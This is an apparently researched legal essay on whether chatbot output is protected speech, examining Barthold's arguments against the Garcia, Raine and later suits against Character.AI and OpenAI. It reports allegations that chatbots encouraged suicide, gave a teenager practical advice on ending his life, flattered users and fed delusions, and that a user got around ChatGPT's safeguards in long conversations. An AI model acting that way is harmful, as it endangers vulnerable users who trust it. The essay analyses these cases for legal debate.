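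Barthold also makes a constitutional version of this argument. Discussing bills that would impose a duty of care on AI services, he writes that when the product is speech, "the 'duty' in question is a duty to censor." He means that a company can meet such a duty only by changing what its chatbot says. Courts have long dealt with harmful talk. In *Negligent AI Speech*, Bambauer notes that people have always given each other bad advice and wrong information on a very large scale, and that the internet only made this more visible.

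Some duties over speech would require a company to add words rather than remove them. Garcia's original complaint faulted the defendants for failing to offer help, or to tell her son's parents, when he expressed suicidal thoughts. Barthold is fairly sympathetic to a duty to offer help. California law requires companion chatbots to refer a suicidal user to a crisis line, and he thinks that could conceivably pass strict scrutiny. He objects to cutting the conversation off, which he thinks could be more dangerous than letting it continue. He also objects to letting private plaintiffs enforce the rule, because companies afraid of lawsuits would send referrals at "odd and annoying moments." A negligence suit is this kind of private enforcement, and there he objects less to the precaution than to having a jury decide afterward whether the company did enough.

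### Causation

Ari Cohn raised a separate objection on the podcast, saying that in most states suicide "breaks the chain of causation" because it is so complex that no particular cause is easy to identify. Lawyers call this a superseding cause, a later event that becomes the legal cause of a death even if the defendant's carelessness contributed to it. Conway did not rule on the doctrine, so the defendants could still have used it at trial.

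This defense would have been serious, but it would not have succeeded automatically. A later act generally breaks the chain of causation only if the defendant could not have foreseen it, and Setzer had been telling the company's software about his suicidal thoughts. A trial might have settled whether the company therefore knew about them.

Barthold made the same point about complexity with examples. Katharine Hepburn's brother died by suicide after the family saw a play with a death scene. Barthold himself listened to a bleak Soundgarden lyric perhaps a thousand times as a child without harm. He also described a debate in San Francisco where he argued that the chatbot never encouraged Setzer to die. His opponent read the "come home" message aloud, the audience nodded, and Barthold knew he had lost. He reasoned that if that message is enough for liability, newspapers can no longer print war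 scenes on the front page.

These examples are persuasive that it would be unjust to hold someone liable for a death just because they supplied the final trigger, since almost anything can set off a vulnerable person. They fit *Garcia* less well because the plaintiff alleged ten months of growing dependence, not just a final trigger. A song is also the same for every listener, whereas Character.AI's replies depended on what Setzer had just written.

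He also warned that if liability were triggered so easily, any parent whose child dies by suicide would become "immediately suspect," with lawyers asking what the parent had said the day before. He found it strange that Garcia, an attorney herself, did not see this. The warning has little force against the product claims, because those apply to sellers and parents are not selling their children a product. It has more force against a broad negligence rule. But Barthold's own view of causation would also bring parents under suspicion. If suicide always has many causes, a company sued over a suicide will look for the other causes, starting with the family.

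### Earlier suits over games and music

Character Technologies told Conway that the First Amendment had barred similar claims against other media for decades, according to FIRE. The older cases favor the defense. In *Wilson v. Midway Games* (2002), a mother blamed a video game for an attack on her son, and the judge held that the game's ideas were not a product. In *Watters v. TSR* (1990), an appeals court refused to extend strict liability to the words and pictures of *Dungeons & Dragons*. The court in *James* also refused to extend it to games, films and internet material that had allegedly led a user to kill. A suit over Tupac Shakur's music failed in Texas, where the judge wrote that the public has a right of access to ideas. The suit over Ozzy Osbourne's song "Suicide Solution," which Perrino mentioned on the podcast, also failed.

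Recent cases about interactive services are more mixed. In *Angelilli v. Activision*, an Illinois case about the gaming platform Roblox, the court thought that "addictive" was just another way of calling the platform's features engaging. Conway was criticized on Eric Goldman's blog for not discussing that decision. In litigation over teenagers and social media, however, a federal judge in California held in 2023 that some of the platforms' functions were enough like physical goods to support product claims. Conway cited that ruling alongside one from a California state court that had called Facebook a service.

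A chatbot affects people through words, as the older media do, and adapts to each user, as the newer services do. Barthold can fairly cite the older cases as evidence that courts are reluctant to treat words as defective, but none of those cases involved a product that was answering a particular child's messages about suicide.

### What the chatbot told Setzer

Barthold said on the podcast that the chatbot "didn't encourage the suicide." By his account, it responded with horror when Setzer explicitly mentioned suicide and told him not to do it, and their last exchange was vague and related to *Game of Thrones*. In the paper, he writes more generally that a suit of this kind may "skate past" the fact that the chatbot discouraged suicide.

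One published conversation supports Barthold. Setzer told the Daenerys character that he sometimes thought about killing himself. The character angrily told him not to talk like that and said she would not let him hurt himself. She also said that she would die if she lost him, and he answered that perhaps they could die together. The character discouraged suicide, but she did so as a lover would, which may have strengthened the attachment that Garcia blamed for Setzer's death.

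The complaint also alleged a reply that could be read as encouraging suicide. According to TechSpot's *Court lets mother sue Google, Character.ai over Daenerys Targaryen chatbot's role*, the suit says that the chatbot asked Setzer whether he had a plan. He said he did but expressed doubts about it, and the chatbot allegedly answered, "That's not a reason not to go through with it." Barthold does not mention this reply on the podcast or in the paper. Without the surrounding messages, it is hard to be sure how a reader would have taken it, but his flat statement that the chatbot did not encourage suicide is untenable if the allegation is accurate.

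The meaning of "home" is also open to dispute. In an earlier chat reproduced in Conway's order, Setzer called the world he was in cruel and promised to "keep living and trying to get back to you." Barthold could point out that in this message, returning to Daenerys was a reason to stay alive. Garcia's side could point out that Setzer was already describing her as in another world. The case summary from Garcia's lawyers at Tech Justice Law refers to talk of "shifting" dimensions, which favors the reading that going home meant dying. Someone who had followed all of this might have heard a warning in "What if I told you I could come home right now?", but someone who saw only the last few lines probably would not have.

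### Facilitation

Barthold concedes that the First Amendment might not bar a suit if a chatbot "affirmatively facilitated" a suicide, but he does not define the term. It seems to mean practical help, rather than sympathy or a failure to object. "Please do, my sweet king" would not qualify under that reading. The reply about going through with it comes closer because it urges the act, but it offers no practical help, so Garcia would have needed a court to treat encouragement as facilitation.

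Other defenders of chatbot speech would allow plaintiffs fewer claims. AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* predicts that First Amendment protection would defeat most injury claims, including negligence, unless the plaintiff could prove unlawful incitement. Lyons also lists incitement, along with defamation, true threats and obscenity, as speech that can still lead to liability. Under the incitement test, which was made for human agitators, the speaker must have been trying to produce imminent lawless action and been likely to succeed. A chatbot may have no intentions in the relevant sense, and the company usually does not know about the conversation, so even explicit help from a chatbot might not count as incitement.

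Barthold does not mention intent in his exception, so it may cover cases that incitement would not. A plaintiff who relied on it would have to focus the case on the chatbot's words, which the design theory is meant to avoid.

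## The later suits against OpenAI

Barthold thinks the First Amendment should not bar some suits in which a chatbot "affirmatively facilitated" a suicide. Garcia had little evidence of such facilitation, but the parents of Adam Raine, whose suit is now the best-known case against OpenAI, allege a good deal of it.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco Superior Court on 26 August 2025. Their 16-year-old son, Adam, had died by suicide that April. Courthouse News called the case the first known wrongful death suit against the company and counted seven claims, including negligence, product liability and failure to warn. MLex's *Artificial Intelligence*, a page tracking the case, also lists a claim under California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful and deceptive business practices.

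Adam first used ChatGPT for homework. His parents alleged that over several months it became his confidant and then his "suicide coach." Arshad (2025), in *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself*, reported their allegations that it advised him on how to end his life and discouraged him from turning to his family. This makes their case stronger on the facts than Garcia's, because practical advice needs no interpreting, while a jury in *Garcia* would have had to interpret a few lines of role-play about coming home.

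The Raines wrote that ChatGPT was "functioning exactly as designed" because OpenAI had built it to validate whatever a user told it. *OpenAI Sued Over ChatGPT's Role in California Teen's Suicide* (Godoy, 2025) reports that they blamed features that remembered past conversations, mimicked empathy and flattered the user. They also alleged that OpenAI could detect and stop dangerous conversations. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, they said the company used this technology to block requests for copyrighted material but not conversations about self-harm. They want damages and a court order requiring OpenAI to verify users' ages, refuse questions about methods of self-harm and warn about psychological dependency.

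OpenAI answered in November 2025 that Adam's death was a tragedy but was "not caused by ChatGPT." It said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). Axios' *Parents sue OpenAI over teen's suicide* (2025) had already reported that ChatGPT suggested a help line "again and again" but that Adam got around its safeguards. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that some safeguards might not work in longer conversations, the Los Angeles Times (2025) reported. The referrals are evidence for OpenAI, but they don't rebut the allegation about what ChatGPT wrote between those referrals.

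The case has moved slowly. In February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy coordinated it with 11 other California suits so that one judge would handle them all. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) records that OpenAI supported this and Matthew Raine opposed it. Murphy also paused all 12 cases until a trial judge took over. By 1 December 2026 the group had grown to 33 suits before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). In these suits OpenAI argues, as Character Technologies did in Orlando, that its chatbot is a service and not a product.

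### Would Barthold call it facilitation?

Barthold does not discuss *Raine* in either of his main statements. He recorded the FIRE podcast a month before the Raines sued, and his March 2026 paper mentions no suit against OpenAI. In autumn 2025 he also recorded *Algorithms, AI, and Product Liability*, an episode of his own Tech Policy Podcast, with Ari Cohn and Tom Kurland, a lawyer at Patterson Belknap. The episode's published summary lists topics such as "Causation, shmausation" and "AI, suicide, and you," but no case.

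In the paper, Barthold discusses the suicide suits as a group, so applying his views to any one suit requires inference. He thinks AI companies should take the suits "extremely seriously" and work to prevent more deaths, but he sees each suit as essentially a complaint that somebody read a chatbot's words and was influenced by them.

That description fits *Raine* badly. Giving a suicidal teenager practical advice goes beyond influencing him, and on an ordinary reading of Barthold's exception, it is facilitation. If the Raines can prove facilitation, Barthold would presumably have to accept that the First Amendment does not bar their claim. He could still demand strong proof, and he could argue that OpenAI had no special duty to Adam and did not cause his death. He might add that the same information is in books, but a chatbot, unlike a book, can respond to someone who has just said he wants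 to die.

It is harder to say whether encouragement would be enough. Four other families invoke a California law against deliberately aiding or encouraging a suicide, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). In *State v. Melchert-Dinkel* (2014), which involved a man who had urged strangers online to kill themselves, the Minnesota Supreme Court struck down the state's ban on encouraging or advising suicide but upheld its ban on assisting one. California courts don't have to follow that decision, but if they did, allegations of practical help would be much more likely to survive than allegations of encouragement. The families also have to show that somebody acted deliberately, which is difficult when the words came from software.

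One of the newest cases has both kinds of allegation. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died in April 2026. According to The San Francisco Focal, his father alleges that ChatGPT became a sort of philosophy mentor to him and described ancient figures like Seneca as dying in "classic Stoic fashion." Barthold's objection is strong here, because a court that made OpenAI pay for a romantic view of Seneca would be punishing an idea. But the father also alleges that ChatGPT, at Mathias's request, helped him schedule social media posts to appear after his death. That would be practical help for someone who had announced a plan, though not help with the act itself, and it is unclear whether Barthold's exception would cover it.

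### Adults, delusions and violence

On 6 November 2025 two groups that had represented Garcia, the Social Media Victims Law Center and Tech Justice Law Project, filed seven more suits. Four concerned suicides. In the other three, survivors alleged that ChatGPT had induced delusions, leading to harms such as involuntary commitment, damaged reputations and debt, according to Tech Justice Law Project. Six of the seven users were adults. Fortune (2025) reported that the lawyers accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, too early and despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic."

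Barthold's arguments are strongest against the adults' claims about delusions. He thinks readers should judge ideas for themselves, and he questions whether a state may forbid a chatbot to agree too much even with a minor. He would presumably be more doubtful about awarding damages to an adult because a chatbot agreed with him. The obvious reply is that a deluded person cannot judge what he reads, and that OpenAI allegedly knew its model made such people worse. That seems fair, but I think a rule based on it would be hard to draft, because it would have to separate feeding a delusion from encouraging an eccentric belief.

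In the suits over violence, the victims were not the chatbot's users. The estate of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old woman in Connecticut, sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft in December 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had intensified her son's "paranoid delusions" before he killed her and himself, Fortune (2025) reported. A judge allowed a separate federal suit by the son's estate to proceed in April 2026, according to Law360's *Emily Lyons v. OpenAi Foundation et al* (2025). Barthold could say that the son still had a right to read what he liked, and that courts rejected similar claims by victims' families in the video game cases, but his trust in the reader's judgment is less reassuring when someone else is harmed.

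The families suing over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, allege instead that OpenAI had flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning" but failed to report her to the authorities, according to Michigan Public (2026). Barthold's speech argument barely applies to this part of their case, which is about what the company did with its knowledge. An argument about duty might apply, because the law seldom requires anyone to prevent another person's crime. OpenAI has used that defense in a suit over the Florida State University shooting, saying it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. If it did flag the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account, it will have more trouble claiming ignorance in that case.

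### The states' suits

State attorneys general sued later than the families did. Kentucky's 2026 suit against Character Technologies was the first state action over an AI chatbot, according to Bloomberg Law's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026). Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026, after a criminal investigation tied to the Florida State shooting led to the complaint. eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* reported that a coalition of 42 states then subpoenaed records on how the company keeps users engaged and treats minors.

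On 14 October eight more states sued OpenAI: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They filed separately but share lawyers, and their complaints have long passages in common. Their main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026) in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. The allegedly misleading signs of safety include the app's age ratings of 12+ and 13+ and a pledge to devote more computing power to safety research. The states also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent.

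*Multiple states suing OpenAI, claiming its ChatGPT harms children, deceives adults* (Phillips, 2026) notes that these suits rest on consumer-protection laws. In their wrongful death claim, the Raines have to connect OpenAI's conduct to one death, and any damages would compensate for that death. A state instead has to show that the company misled consumers or treated them unfairly. The rules vary, but a state generally does not need to prove that the deception killed anyone, and it usually seeks penalties and court orders. OpenAI's argument that Adam Raine was suicidal before he used ChatGPT would therefore help it little in Iowa. A state can use his conversations as evidence that the safety claims were false.

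Barthold's paper came out before any of the states sued OpenAI, so it does not address those suits. But he writes that a person can favor "consumer protections" and still regard chatbot output as protected speech. He also distinguishes that output from commercial speech, which he defines as speech about a commercial transaction. His definition implies that an age rating or safety claim made to sell the app is commercial speech, which the First Amendment does not protect if it is misleading. Of all the claims against OpenAI, the claim that it misled consumers with such statements is the one his objections most clearly do not cover.

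It avoids them only as long as the states stick to what OpenAI said about ChatGPT. They also complain that ChatGPT flatters users and mimics human emotion to keep them engaged, and Barthold would presumably see that as an attack on its speech. Remedies could raise the same problem, since an order to make ChatGPT less agreeable would change its replies, while an order to stop advertising the app as safe would not. Some of the deception claims also look weak. The states cite OpenAI's largely abandoned nonprofit status as part of a façade of safety, but I doubt many parents considered it before letting a child use the app.

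### The base-rate argument

Barthold makes a more general point about causation in a footnote to his paper. He writes that some people will die by suicide soon after using a chatbot because "many people use chatbots and some people commit suicide."

The arithmetic supports him. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users in October 2025. According to World Health Organization figures, about 9 in 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. At that rate, about 72,000 ChatGPT users would die by suicide each year, or nearly 1,400 a week, even if the chatbot had no effect on any of them. The true figure could be well above or below that, since the users are not representative of the world's population. Even so, a few dozen lawsuits are no evidence that ChatGPT raises the suicide rate.

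That month, OpenAI published its own estimate that 0.15% of users active in a given week, or about 1.2 million people, have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The estimate does not count attempts or deaths, or show how ChatGPT replied. It also does not show whether the conversations left these people better or worse off, which would require comparing them with similar people who had not used a chatbot.

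None of these figures can show what happened to one person. Some drivers will have fatal heart attacks at the wheel, but an investigator still checks the brakes after a driver dies. Coincidence can explain why someone who died had recently used ChatGPT, but not why ChatGPT gave him practical advice, if it did.

A damning transcript does not prove causation either. Adam Raine might have died without ChatGPT, and his earlier suicidal thoughts are serious evidence for that. His parents have to persuade a jury that ChatGPT made a real difference, though not that it was the only cause. Barthold's footnote is a useful warning against assuming that it did, but it does not help much in deciding the question once the jury has the messages.

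The figures could even hurt OpenAI on negligence. OpenAI estimates that about 1.2 million people a week show signs of suicidal planning, so it can hardly call such conversations unforeseeable. If its safeguards failed for 1% of those people, that would be 12,000 a week.

### What Barthold would accept instead

California's SB 243, enacted in 2025, is the crisis-referral law that Barthold thinks might survive strict scrutiny. Preventing suicide is a compelling interest, and a referral is a narrow way to pursue it, even though Barthold thinks the message partly makes the company express the government's opinion. The law also requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a protocol for keeping the chatbots from producing suicide or self-harm content.

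Barthold reads the rule about content as pressure to end the conversation. He admits that the rule could mean only that a chatbot must not make things worse, but he expects cautious companies to have theirs "clam up" at the first hint of trouble. OpenAI's estimate that 1.2 million people showed warning signs supports his concern. Even if all of the roughly 1,400 weekly deaths in the calculation above fell within that group, a chatbot that stopped talking to everyone in it would cut off more than 800 people for each one who was about to die, and some of them may have had nobody else to talk to.

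The first argument for cutting people off comes from *Raine*. Barthold would instead require the referral and let the chatbot keep talking, but by OpenAI's own account, ChatGPT referred Adam to help more than 100 times and the conversations went on. Ending a conversation early also makes some sense if safeguards weaken as it gets longer. The Raines' request that ChatGPT refuse questions about suicide methods may offer a workable middle course. A chatbot could refuse the question, give the crisis line and keep talking, which would fit Barthold's more generous reading of SB 243.

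For minors, he also wants states to encourage parental controls that families can adjust to a child's age and maturity. This is sensible but limited, because parents have to see a danger before they use the controls. Mathias Habib's father said of his son's use of ChatGPT, "We were not worried."

Barthold also objects to SB 243's private enforcement, which he expects to produce needless referrals. His worry is reasonable. Only people who have suffered an injury can sue under the law, but they can recover at least $1,000 per violation plus legal fees, which could add up quickly against a service with millions of users.

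Still, private plaintiffs have been faster than the states. Garcia sued in 2024 and the Raines in 2025, while no state sued a chatbot company until 2026. Families often have the transcripts, and they have more reason than a busy attorney general to sue over one child's death. An unnecessary referral briefly irritates a user, and a legislature could reasonably accept many of them to prevent one death.
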